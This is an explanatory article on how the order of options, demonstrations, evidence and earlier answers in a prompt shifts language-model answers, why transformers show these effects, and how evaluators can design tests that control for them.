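# Order effects in prompts and how to control for them when evaluating language models

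## What order effects are and where they enter a prompt

An order effect is a change in an answer that comes only from the sequence in which the same material appears. Survey researchers knew it in people long before anyone put questions to language models, and one of their best-known cases is a Gallup poll of 6–7 September 1997. Gallup asked 1,002 people whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore. Half of them heard the Clinton question first, the other half the Gore question. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the share who agreed, taken from a 2002 review by Moore:

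| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

Gore led Clinton by 18 points when only first questions were compared, but by 3 points when only second questions were compared. Moore called this a consistency effect, in which the ratings move closer together once respondents have the other man in mind. Gore's lead was nearly the same within each half of the sample, at 10 points in the group asked about Clinton first and 11 points in the group asked about Gore first. A pollster who used only one order would therefore have had no reason to suspect an effect, and could not have learned how much each rating depended on its position.

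Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, applied the design to language models. Kang asked one question, kept the answer in the conversation, and asked the other, then did the same in reverse order. Gallup needed two groups because a person cannot unhear the first question, but the same model can answer in both orders as long as each order gets its own conversation.

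### What a model receives and what it returns

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most probable token. At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

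The context is all the text available to the model when it answers. In a chat system, it consists of turns, which are messages labeled by role. System messages contain general instructions, user messages contain material and questions, and model messages contain replies. The model's earlier replies stay in the context and affect the next answer as any other text would. A fresh context is a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier test items.

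A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Its canonical order is the order in which its makers published the questions. A condition is one version of a prompt or scenario that an evaluation compares with other versions. For example, an evaluation might present the same medical case with a male patient in one condition and a female patient in another.

Only the order inside a context can produce an order effect. A script that sends several hundred prompts as separate calls also sends them in some sequence, but the model has no access to that sequence because no call contains a trace of the others. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) ran their trials this way in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*. The sending order can still spoil a comparison because providers can silently update a model under the same version name, as Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) warn in *Same Evidence,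 Different Answer*. An evaluator who runs all of one condition on Monday and all of another on Friday may therefore be comparing two models. Mixing the conditions over time guards against this problem, which is separate from order effects in the prompt.

### The four places

**Answer options.** The question might be which planet has the shorter year:

- A. Venus, B. Mercury
- A. Mercury, B. Venus

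In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues gave 18 models that handle both text and images the same items in six orders each. When the options were reordered, the flip rate (the share of items on which the content of the chosen option changed at least once) ranged from 9% for ChatGPT 5.5 to 79% for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B. Some of that is random variation, which a later paragraph covers. Even an instruction to answer "Yes or No" puts options in an order, so Armstrong (2026) averaged over two versions of the instruction in *Written Once, Read Differently*.

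**Demonstrations.** A demonstration is a solved example placed in the prompt before the question, as in few-shot prompting. Here a model has to label the third film review:

- "Loved it": positive. "Fell asleep": negative. "It passes the time": ?
- "Fell asleep": negative. "Loved it": positive. "It passes the time": ?

Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that the order of demonstrations affects results. This does not hold for every task, since Paruchuri and colleagues found no reliable effect when they reordered worked examples for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

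**Evidence or premises.** The model has to judge guilt, or draw a conclusion, from several statements:

- His fingerprints were on the safe. A colleague saw him in another city that night.
- A colleague saw him in another city that night. His fingerprints were on the safe.

Bessis and colleagues varied the order of evidence in six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with an incriminating and an exonerating part, and asked models to rate guilt from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's ratings clearly depended on which part came first or last, while GPT-5.2's depended on it less. The researchers insist on separating this effect from that of answer-option order, because the order of options affects the moment of response, while the order of evidence affects how information accumulates. The distinction matters in practice because when a search system fetches documents and pastes them into a prompt, the software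 decides the order of the evidence, and the user usually never sees that order.

**Earlier questions, with the model's own answers.** This is the Gallup design:

- Is chess a sport? (the model answers) Is chess physically demanding?
- Is chess physically demanding? (the model answers) Is chess a sport?

Reversing the order of two questions puts both another question and its answer before whichever question now comes second. To isolate the effect of the answer, Armstrong kept the questions in the same order and switched only the first answer between Yes and No, which changes a single token. Over 3,600 question pairs, that switch changed the probability of a Yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of 22 open-weight models, and by 71 points in the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Armstrong inserted the first answers rather than letting the models produce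 them, so the figures measure the effect of an earlier answer, not how often a model would have given it.

### A definition, and where it stops applying

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, state the formal requirement for answer options, and it extends easily to demonstrations and evidence. Let *x* be the part of the prompt that stays put, and let the remaining pieces stand in some order π. The model gives each possible answer *a* a probability *p*(*a* | *x*, π). There is no order effect if, for every answer and for any two orders π and π′,

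*p*(*a* | *x*, π) = *p*(*a* | *x*, π′).

Liu and colleagues work mostly with a weaker requirement, that only the most probable answer stay the same. A model can meet it even when order changes its probabilities a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives Mercury, the correct answer, a probability of 0.90 when it is listed first and 0.60 when it is listed second. Mercury is the top answer both times, so an evaluator who always takes the top answer sees no order effect. But when answers are sampled at temperature 1, the error rate rises from 10% to 40%.

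Answers have to be matched by content rather than by letter, because a model that replies "A" to both versions of the planet question has chosen Venus once and Mercury once. When the order of questions changes, the comparison is between answers to the same question in each order, as with Gore's 68% and 60%.

An order effect, as defined here, is a difference in a model's answers, so a difference only in its internal states does not count. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that when they answered accurately across different orders of the same premises, their internal states still differed by order.

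All of this assumes that reordering preserves meaning, and often it does not. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) notes that nobody would want a model to ignore word order, then lists cases where invariance is desirable: answer options, facts in a long context, logical premises, and candidate solutions for a checker. But order matters in a chronology. "She took the tablet. A rash appeared" suggests a side effect, while the reverse order suggests a treatment. A list that the prompt describes as ranked loses its ranking when shuffled, and an option such as "both A and B" stops making sense once A and B have moved. In such cases, the model may change its answer because it understood the prompt.

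Some existing test sets contain many items in which order carries meaning. Paruchuri and colleagues screened their image questions for items that refer to an image by its position and excluded 52 of 70 from one set, Mantis-Eval, and 5 of 200 from another, MedFrameQA. *RoToR* (2025) also warns that tasks researchers treat as indifferent to order can include inputs where order matters. Other cases are borderline. Paruchuri and colleagues shuffle retrieved documents that came in order of rank and count a changed answer as a flip. That seems fair if the prompt presents the documents as a plain collection, but less fair if it tells the model that the most relevant one comes first. Evaluators should decide such cases item by item before the run, because afterwards they may be tempted to find a meaning in any order that gave an awkward result.

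### Sampling noise and wording

A changed answer after a reordering does not prove an order effect, since the model might have changed its answer anyway. Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the problem, because providers' systems can still vary a little, and some providers do not accept the setting for their reasoning models. Disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt in the same order is called the noise floor. To measure it, Paruchuri and colleagues sent the same prompt six times in the same order to two Gemini models at temperature 0, then compared the result with six different orders. On the screened MedFrameQA items, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 3% of items without reordering and on 10% with it. For Gemini-Flash 3, the figures were 10% and 14%. The two models look similar on the reordered runs alone, but most of Flash's changes came from variation between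 runs, not from the order.

Order effects also differ from wording effects, which come from changing the sentences themselves rather than their order. CBS News asked random halves of its sample different versions of a favourability question about Bill Clinton. By August 1998, people were much less likely to answer positively to the version with the phrase "Thinking about Bill Clinton as a person" than to the one about their overall opinion. If an evaluation rephrases and reorders a prompt at the same time, evaluators cannot tell which change affected the results.

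### Primacy, recency, position bias and carryover

Primacy is the extra influence of what comes first, and recency is the extra influence of what comes last. In people, the direction depends partly on the form of the question. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, where respondents heard two choices read aloud, and found mostly recency. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports both effects in one language model, GPT-5-mini. The model shifted by up to 15.8 percentage points towards the first-listed option when it restated its verdict in open form, and by up to 23.3 points towards the last-listed option when the question called for yes or no. The other models in that comparison showed little of either effect.

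Position bias is the broader term for a tendency to favour whatever is in a certain position, regardless of its content. The position may be at either end of a list or in the middle. With lettered options, a model that favours the first option may be favouring its position or the letter "A". *Bits or permutations* (2026) cites work from 2023 that identified the letters themselves as one main cause of the preference. Reordering the options under fixed letters cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter.

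A model can also have many order effects and no position bias. Suppose it answers 100 two-option questions, each in both orders (illustrative numbers again). On 10 questions it picks whichever option comes first, on another 10 whichever comes last, and on the other 80 it picks the same content in both orders. It then chooses the first option exactly half the time, even though its answers to 20 questions depend on the order.

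Carryover is the influence of an earlier item or condition, or the answer to it, on a later one in the same context. It depends on what came before, whereas position bias depends only on where an item or condition appears. Counterbalancing means running a planned set of orders so that each condition appears equally often in each position. This evens out position bias but not necessarily carryover. *AMEL* (2026) found carryover when models judged a series of items in one conversation, and the effect was strongest on items the model was already uncertain about.

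In the simplest account of carryover, respondents sometimes repeat their first answer and otherwise answer the second question as if it stood alone. Kang works out what this implies. With a repetition rate of 40%, the first-position figures from the Gallup poll predict 57.2% for Clinton and 60.8% for Gore when each is asked about second, very close to the actual 57% and 60%. The fit is partly luck. Kang notes that the account requires larger shifts when the two questions differ more, a pattern that data on people do not generally show. Many models contradict the account more clearly, because an earlier Yes makes a later Yes less likely. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Armstrong found a pull towards the earlier answer in only 12% of question pairs when the system prompt described an opinion survey, and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

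## Why the order of a prompt changes the answer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises that vector in a series of layers. Information passes from one token to another only through attention, a step that mixes the vectors of other tokens into each token's own. The mix is a weighted average, so some tokens contribute far more than others. Models that write text one token at a time almost always use causal attention, in which a rule called the causal mask gives every later token a weight of zero. A token's vector therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it.

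### Attention in one direction

As a full prompt, the planet question is "Which planet has the shorter year? A. Venus, B. Mercury. Answer:". The vectors for "Venus" can include information from the question but not from "Mercury", which comes later. The vectors for "Mercury" can include information from both the question and "Venus", so they may already contain a comparison. The model produces its answer from the vector of the final token, which can draw on the vectors for both options but can't change them. If the options swap places, the vectors for "Mercury" are the ones without the comparison. The final token therefore draws on different information in the two versions, although the words are the same.

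Different vectors can still produce the same answer, and on an easy question they usually do. Set-Based Prompting, which hides the options from one another, removes the difference between the vectors.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested the effect of causal attention by putting the passage in four-option reading-comprehension questions either before the question and options or after them. Across 21 open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. Under causal attention, the vectors for options that precede the passage contain no information from it. The models did about as well with the passage last as they did without it.

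Unfamiliarity with the passage-last format probably doesn't explain the gap. If it did, the gap should be larger in models with further training on instructions, where the usual format is common, but it was nearly identical in nine matched pairs of models with and without that training. Five demonstrations in the unusual format also raised accuracy by only 3.1%. Forgetting the options while processing a long passage doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat the options, the models did so about as accurately or better with the passage last.

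The researchers then intervened in the same 21 models:

| Prompt and intervention | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, attention from options to passage blocked | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, option vectors copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

Copying the vectors is the most informative of these tests because it changes only the options' vectors and leaves the prompt the same. It recovers 6 of the 14.7 points, so those vectors account for part of the gap but perhaps not all of it. Blocking attention is a less precise test. If it only reproduced the effect of putting the passage last, accuracy should have fallen to about 54.5%. Accuracy fell 12 points further, probably because the models had never run with such a mask and the block harmed them in other ways.

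Ok and Lee also tested BERT and similar models, which have no causal mask, so every token can draw on every other. The gap for these models was 0.02 points. This supports the explanation, although these models also differ from modern chat models in many other ways.

Putting the passage last lowered the score by 22.4 points when the correct option was A, but by only 9.9 when it was D. The causal mask alone cannot explain this difference, because it hides the passage from all four options equally. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage, which suggests that distance matters too.

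### Depth and distance

The mask also has an effect that builds up over the layers. Suppose, for illustration, that a context contains three tokens and that each token divides its attention equally between itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the third token's vector is an equal mix of all three. In the second layer, it averages three vectors that are already mixes, and every one of them contains the first token. The third token's vector then consists of:

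| Layers | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 2, each keeping half of the old vector | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a network with only causal attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. Limiting each token to a fixed number of preceding tokens slows this convergence but does not stop it.

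Real models do not end up with all their attention on the first token. One reason is that their layers have residual connections, which the theory of Wu and colleagues leaves out. These connections add each layer's result to the old vector instead of replacing that vector. The last row of the table includes them and has a U shape, with the first and last tokens counting for more than the middle one.

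Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out the general case. Let *x* be a position in a long context, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let *H* be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the influence of position *x* on the final vector is

(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer, this value is 1 everywhere. With more layers, it grows without limit towards the start of the prompt and drops to zero at the end. Residual connections raise it again at the end. If each layer keeps a share *k* of the old vector, then after *H* layers the last token keeps at least *k*^*H* of its own content, which can be a lot or very little depending on *k*.

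Chowdhury checked the theory on the 24-layer model Qwen2-0.5B by measuring how strongly the input at each of 2,048 positions affected the final vector. The U shape was present before training, when the weights were random. The trained model kept the overall shape when averaged over 200 texts, but it also showed sharp peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks fell on the boundaries between them, so training had added a response to the structure of the text.

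In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) also use the mask and residual connections to derive profiles that are often U-shaped. According to Chowdhury, the predicted profiles closely matched those of trained models, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.98. Chowdhury objects that the team took the strength of the residual connections from trained models, which makes it hard to tell how much of the profile comes from the architecture and how much from training.

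Position encodings, which give the model explicit information about token positions, also contribute to order effects. RoPE, a common type, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position, so the result depends on the distance between two tokens. Wu and colleagues show that under certain conditions this favours nearby tokens within each layer, while the mask favours early tokens across layers. The balance is easiest to calculate for a simpler encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty *m* from the attention score for every token of distance. After about *t* layers, the most influential token is roughly *t* / (*e*^*m* − 1) positions back. With a penalty of 0.5, that is 37 positions for 24 layers and 74 for 48 layers. Influence therefore shifts towards earlier text as layers are added, and towards recent text as the penalty increases.

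Chowdhury found almost the same U shape with and without RoPE in models with random weights, because rotating random vectors leaves them just as random. RoPE can still have an effect once training has given the vectors some structure.

Wu and colleagues tested their predictions on small attention-only networks. Each network was given eight labeled items and had to output the label of the one that matched a final query. The matching item was equally likely to appear at any of the eight positions during training, but the networks still did better when it came early. This advantage was larger in networks with more layers, and RoPE reduced it.

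The theory is solid for simplified networks but less informative about evaluation results. Chowdhury states that influence on the final vector does not directly measure how accurately a model retrieves information. The theory is also mainly relevant to long contexts, where a fact may be thousands of tokens from either end. Four short answer options may span only a few dozen tokens near the end of a prompt, so a U-shaped curve over the whole context does not show whether a model will favour A or D.

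### Habits from training

Training can teach a model to favour a particular letter or position in a list. For example, if C was the correct answer more often than the other letters in the quizzes in its training text, the model could learn to choose C when it is uncertain.

In the simplest case, the influence of such a habit adds to the influence of what the model knows when both are measured in log-odds. The log-odds of one answer over another are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With two possible answers, log-odds of 0 mean 50% for each, log-odds of 1 mean 73% for the favoured answer, and log-odds of 3 mean 95%.

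Suppose a model's knowledge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of Mercury over Venus, and a habit of favouring option A adds 0.8 to the log-odds of whichever answer is listed there. If Mercury is option A, its log-odds are 1.3 and its probability is 79%. If Mercury is option B, its log-odds are −0.3 and its probability is 43%, so the model chooses Venus. With stronger knowledge that adds 3 instead of 0.5, the same habit moves Mercury's probability only between 98% and 90%, and the model chooses Mercury in both orders. A habit of constant strength can therefore change many answers on a hard test and almost none on an easy one.

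Wu and colleagues deliberately induced such biases by training two-layer networks on data in which the matching item was always first or last. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and were less accurate when the matching item was in the middle. A network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning.

Wu and colleagues found no U-shaped accuracy curve when the training data were balanced, or with the other imbalances they tried. This is hard to reconcile with Chowdhury's claim that the U shape exists before training. But Chowdhury measured influence inside a full-size architecture, while Wu and colleagues measured accuracy in very small networks. The architecture may make the ends of the input more influential, and biased data may then teach the model to rely on them.

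For large models, the evidence about learned habits is less direct. The 2023 work on option letters, mentioned above, found a preference for certain letters, which position alone cannot explain. But researchers cannot tell from a preference for "A" which training data produced it, and developers seldom publish those data. Ok and Lee's comparison of models with and without instruction training also shows that familiarity does not explain every order effect. An evaluator can measure a preference for a letter or slot without knowing where it came from, but the next version of the model may not share it.

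### How models use demonstrations

When a prompt contains demonstrations, the model has to infer from them which label belongs to which kind of text. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters do this. The prompts contained up to 12 short sentences, each followed by a label, and ended with an unlabeled sentence. Many prompts used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", with one label for sentences about animals, for example, and the other for sentences about food. These labels had no prior meaning, so the model could learn the pairing only from the prompt.

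Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which calculate separate sets of attention weights. Gao and Gao disabled heads, or replaced their output with output from a slightly different prompt, and measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-odds of the correct label over the wrong one. They found that the models use the demonstrations as a lookup table:

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as "animals", into the vector of the label that follows it.
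2. At the end of the prompt, about 90 heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao call these heads readers.
3. About two dozen other heads, which they call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label.

Order matters because the reader heads attend more to later demonstrations. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label to the last, which multiplies the attention weight by about 1.6 to 2.3. The brake heads counteract this. When Gao and Gao disabled 24 of them in Qwen3-4B, the model favoured whichever label came last. The margin also rose by 1.39, compared with 0.22 when they disabled 24 random heads, because the brake heads suppress correct labels as well as wrong ones.

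With the brakes working, changing the order of 12 demonstrations left the average margin unchanged, but it moved the margin by more than 1 on half of the prompts. The average margin on 12-demonstration prompts was only 0.68, which corresponds to a 66% chance of the correct label, counting only the two labels. A drop of 1 would reduce that chance to 42%, making the wrong label more likely. So the order can decide many answers here even without an average position bias. The effect on overall accuracy varies between tasks.

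Gao and Gao do not know how the brakes arise. They expected further training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen them, since a preference for recent labels does more damage in such prompts. But after 400 training steps, disabling the brakes raised the margin by 1.32, about the same as the 1.44 in a model they trained on prompts with few demonstrations.

The study supports its account well within its setting. The researchers confirmed the main groups of heads on new prompts and compared them with random groups of the same size. But the setting is narrow, with short sentences, mostly two classes, and no more than 12 demonstrations in most tests. The details also vary between models. Three heads account for most of the order effect in SmolLM3-3B, while many heads contribute in Qwen3-4B. Gao and Gao found readers and brakes in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but this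 does not show that the average stays neutral at every size or when the demonstrations are long worked problems.

### The model's own earlier answer

Armstrong's experiment, which switched a model's first answer between Yes and No, also shows what happens inside the model. Its 3,600 question pairs used six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. Only one token differed between the two versions of a conversation, so that token caused any difference in the second answer.

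Armstrong calls the effect coupling and measures it in log-odds. Let ℓ be the log-odds of Yes over No in the answer to the second question. Then

coupling = ℓ(after a first answer of Yes) − ℓ(after a first answer of No).

Positive coupling means that the first answer pulls the second one towards itself. Negative coupling means that it pushes the second one away.

Suppose a model has answered No to "Is chess a sport?" and its log-odds of answering Yes to "Is chess physically demanding?" are 0, which is a probability of 50%. With a coupling of 1, a Yes to the first question would have raised the log-odds to 1 and the probability to 73%. The same coupling has much less effect when the model is already sure of its answer. If the log-odds rise from 4 to 5, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

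In Armstrong's results, the instruction-trained models answered about two-thirds of the second questions with at least 99% probability when asked them alone. An evaluation that records only the final Yes or No could miss a strong influence on these questions but detect it on harder ones.

The direction of the effect varied widely between models. Most pairs had positive coupling in all three base models, which have had no instruction training, but fewer than half did in 15 of the 19 instruction-trained models. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the share of positive pairs was 93% in the base version and 48% in the instruction-trained version. So a model's later answers can't be assumed to be generally consistent with its earlier ones.

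To find the cause, Armstrong compared the model's vectors at the first answer after Yes and after No. The difference between the two vectors had a similar direction across questions and topics. How similar this direction was for two questions also predicted their coupling on subjects that Armstrong had set aside for testing, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85.

Armstrong then removed the shared direction by setting each vector's component along it to a typical value in a series of layers, so that the component no longer distinguished Yes from No. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, and an average of 6% remained in the instruction-trained ones. Removing a random direction from the instruction-trained models left between 75% and 106%. This is strong evidence that the coupling depends on the shared direction.

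The direction does more than record the previous answer. Armstrong also removed it while models answered single questions, with no previous answer to record. Even with a gentler removal that didn't change the first token of the context, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer as before on only 66% of questions, and Qwen3-1.7B on 60%. In these two models, the direction seems to be part of a general tendency to say yes or no. Sixteen of the 19 instruction-trained models kept at least 90% of their answers.

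The sign of the coupling depends mainly on how the answer to the second question responds to the direction. Armstrong added a fixed amount of the direction to the vectors and recorded which way the second answer moved. In the three base models, the answer moved the opposite way for 0% to 21% of questions. In their instruction-trained versions, this rose to between 14% and 49%. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of the same base models, it was 96%.

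In this model, as mentioned earlier, changing the system prompt from an opinion survey to a helpful assistant reversed the usual effect. Armstrong traced the reversal to the attention heads. The ten heads that contributed most to the coupling under the survey prompt reduced it under the assistant prompt. The direction itself still predicted which pairs had stronger coupling, so the model recorded its answer in a similar way but used the record differently. Five other models in the same comparison used mostly the same heads under both prompts.

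An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the influence of earlier answers measured under one system prompt will be the same under another. Tests with single pairs of yes/no questions also don't show what happens when dozens of verdicts accumulate in a conversation. Armstrong notes that answers the model generates itself, or answers on a scale, may also affect later answers differently from the inserted Yes and No.

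### From open models to closed ones

Researchers can disable attention heads or replace vectors inside a model only if they have its weights. The largest models Armstrong tested had about 70 billion parameters, and the other experiments of this kind used models with 9 billion or fewer. Developers of closed frontier models do not release the weights and rarely describe the attention and position encodings in detail, so outsiders can test these models only by changing the prompt and observing the answer.

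In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) ran a test of this kind in February and March 2025 by sending the entire prompt twice in a row to seven models, including versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude. Every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy, so repetition should help if causal attention was blocking useful information. It should help most when the answer options come before the question.

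Both predictions held. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. The gains on multiple-choice tests were larger when the options came first. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length did not cause the gains. These results suggest that causal attention limits closed models too, although repetition could also help in other ways. The study tested models older than today's frontier systems and measured accuracy, not whether answers changed with order.

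Step-by-step reasoning may weaken this cause, because the reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition made little difference when models reasoned step by step, with 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. Ok and Lee report that reasoning reduced the gap between passage-first and passage-last prompts by 83.4% in a Gemini model and by about half in their open-weight models. In the open-weight models, however, the gap narrowed because accuracy fell with both orders, and fell further with the passage first. Ok and Lee also scored the reasoning runs differently, so accuracies with and without reasoning are not directly comparable.

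These studies provide no comparable outside evidence that closed models have the same brakes or the same shared direction for earlier answers. Even if they do, the effect could be in the opposite direction. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 come from the same base model, but under the survey prompt the first had positive coupling in 52% of pairs and the second in 12%. Evaluators of a closed model can use the mechanisms to decide which orders to vary, but they have to measure the size and direction of the effects on the exact version and system prompt they are evaluating.

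## Deciding whether test items should share a conversation

Before choosing any orders, an evaluator has to decide how much of the test the model will have in its context when it answers each item. Suppose a model has to judge 100 short reports as acceptable or not. The evaluator could use:

- **A fresh context per item.** A script opens a new conversation for each report, sends the instructions and that report, and records the answer.
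- **One conversation.** The script sends the instructions and a report, keeps the answer in the context, sends the next report, and continues like this to the end.
- **One prompt.** The script sends the instructions and all 100 reports in a single message, and the model returns a list of 100 answers.

*MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024), a paper about software for running psychology experiments on language models, uses the term "one-trial-per-run" for designs that give each item a fresh context and "multiple-trials-per-run" for designs in which items share a conversation. The paper suggests sharing a conversation when researchers want to copy a human experiment closely, since human participants usually complete many trials in one sitting, or when they want to study how earlier trials influence later ones.

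### What each design costs and lets in

The figures below are illustrative. They assume instructions of 1,000 tokens, reports of 150 tokens and answers of 50 tokens.

| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Order effects that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context per item | 100 | 115,000 | Those inside an item, such as the order of its options or evidence |
| One conversation | 100 | 1,105,000 | The same, plus carryover from earlier reports and answers |
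| One prompt | 1 | 16,000 | The same, plus the influence of every report on every answer |

One conversation uses the most input because the script must resend the whole conversation with every call. Many providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text, which can reduce this cost considerably. The discount can also apply to fresh contexts if the shared instructions come first. Calls with fresh contexts can also run in parallel, while each call in a conversation has to wait for the previous answer.

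Putting all the reports in one prompt is by far the cheapest option, but it gives the least control. The model reads every report before it answers any, so the last report can affect even the first answer. This can't happen in a conversation where the model answers each report before receiving the next. The model may also skip a report, which shifts every later answer by one place unless the prompt asks for numbered answers.

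A hundred answers from one conversation also provide less independent evidence than a hundred from separate conversations, because a chance error early in a conversation can affect every answer after it. An evaluator who puts several items in the same conversation therefore needs many conversations as well as many items. When Duan and colleagues analysed shared conversations, their statistical model allowed for differences between conversations as well as between items.

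The risk is greatest when a conversation contains several versions of the same item. If a model judges a medical case with a male patient and then the same case with a female patient, its first verdict is still in the context and it can repeat it. Duan and colleagues avoid this by putting the two versions of each item in different conversations.

They also ran a similar experiment in both designs. Three older models completed sentences about people with invented names, such as "Although Pelcra was sick", and the researchers counted feminine pronouns. English speakers are more likely to treat a name as female when it ends in an open syllable (Pelcra) than when it ends in a closed one (Pelcrad). In fresh contexts, GPT-3.5 used feminine pronouns for 68% of open-syllable names and 8% of closed-syllable names. In shared conversations, the figures were 64% and 34%, so the gap between the two kinds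 of name fell from 60 points to 30. The gap also shrank in the other two models. The two designs arranged the instructions differently, so sharing may not be the only cause.

### Judgements after a series of earlier judgements

*AMEL*, a May 2026 study by Sid-Ali Temkit, compares fresh and shared contexts on a larger scale. Temkit wrote 63 items that ask whether code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, or whether a meal is a healthy choice. Twelve models answered them in a fresh context and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. The answers in each history were 90% Yes, 90% No or evenly split. Temkit wrote these answers into the conversation instead of letting the models produce them, and repeated each combination ten times at temperature 1. The main experiment took 84,088 calls.

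The average shift from the clean context was 5.4 percentage points. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The share was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Random variation probably explains only a small part of these changes, since repeated answers to the same item in a clean context agreed about 97% of the time.

Items the models were less certain about shifted more. The average shift was 13.5 points for items where a model's repeated answers in a clean context were most divided, and 4.1 points where they were always the same. Reading the items is a poor way to find the vulnerable ones, because the models answered 79% of the items Temkit had labeled ambiguous the same way every time. Repeated runs identify vulnerable items better, as do token probabilities where the provider supplies them.

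The average shift was about the same after 5 earlier turns as after 50, so keeping batches short may not help much. However, Temkit did not test fewer than 5 turns, and in a separate test of token probabilities, the effect kept growing between 5 and 50 turns in one small model, Llama 3.2 3B.

The size of the effect is less certain than the number of calls suggests. Temkit's software could not extract a Yes or No from 7.1% of the responses, and it failed more often in clean contexts than after a history. To test how much the missing answers could matter, Temkit filled them in with the values that would most weaken or most strengthen the result. The published standardised effect (the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) is −0.17. The extremes are −0.03, which is close to zero, and −0.32, almost twice the published figure. Neither extreme is likely, because each requires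 all the missing answers to distort the result in the same direction.

#### Which way the answers moved

*AMEL* contradicts itself on the direction of the shift. Its formula makes a score positive when a model moves towards the more common answer in the history. For histories with equal numbers of each answer, it counts movement towards No as positive. The average score is negative, yet the paper's summary describes the models as conforming to the history. The breakdown shows how much depends on the reading:

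| Earlier answers | Mean score | If the formula is right | If the summary is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly No | −11.3 points | More Yes | More No |
| Mostly Yes | +5.3 points | More Yes | More Yes |
| Half and half | −10.1 points | More Yes | More No |

Several details support the formula. An appendix lists five comments, each with a score of −1, that GPT-4.1 Nano always called inappropriate in a clean context and always called appropriate after mostly No answers. On the code items, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B also gave Yes a higher probability after both kinds of one-sided history. But these checks cover only two small models, and Temkit's prose repeatedly describes the opposite. Until someone recalculates the scores from the published responses, the study is evidence that earlier judgements change later ones, but not of the direction of the change.

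Balancing the earlier answers does not restore the clean-context result. Histories with equal numbers of Yes and No answers moved the models' later answers almost as far as histories of mostly No answers, and in the same direction. Much of this shift seems to depend on the earlier turns being judgements. When Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgements with 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shift on code items fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B.

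In a further experiment, three small models each answered 21 items in one conversation, with their earlier answers left in the context. When the items were sorted by expected answer, the share of No answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth position. Some of that rise was correct, because the items with an expected answer of No came last. When expected Yes and No items alternated, the trend disappeared, but the average score differed from the clean-context result by 11.6 points, compared with 1.5 points for the sorted items. Temkit recommends mixing the items when fresh contexts are too expensive. This is reasonable protection against a trend within the batch, but the scores may still differ from those from separate conversations.

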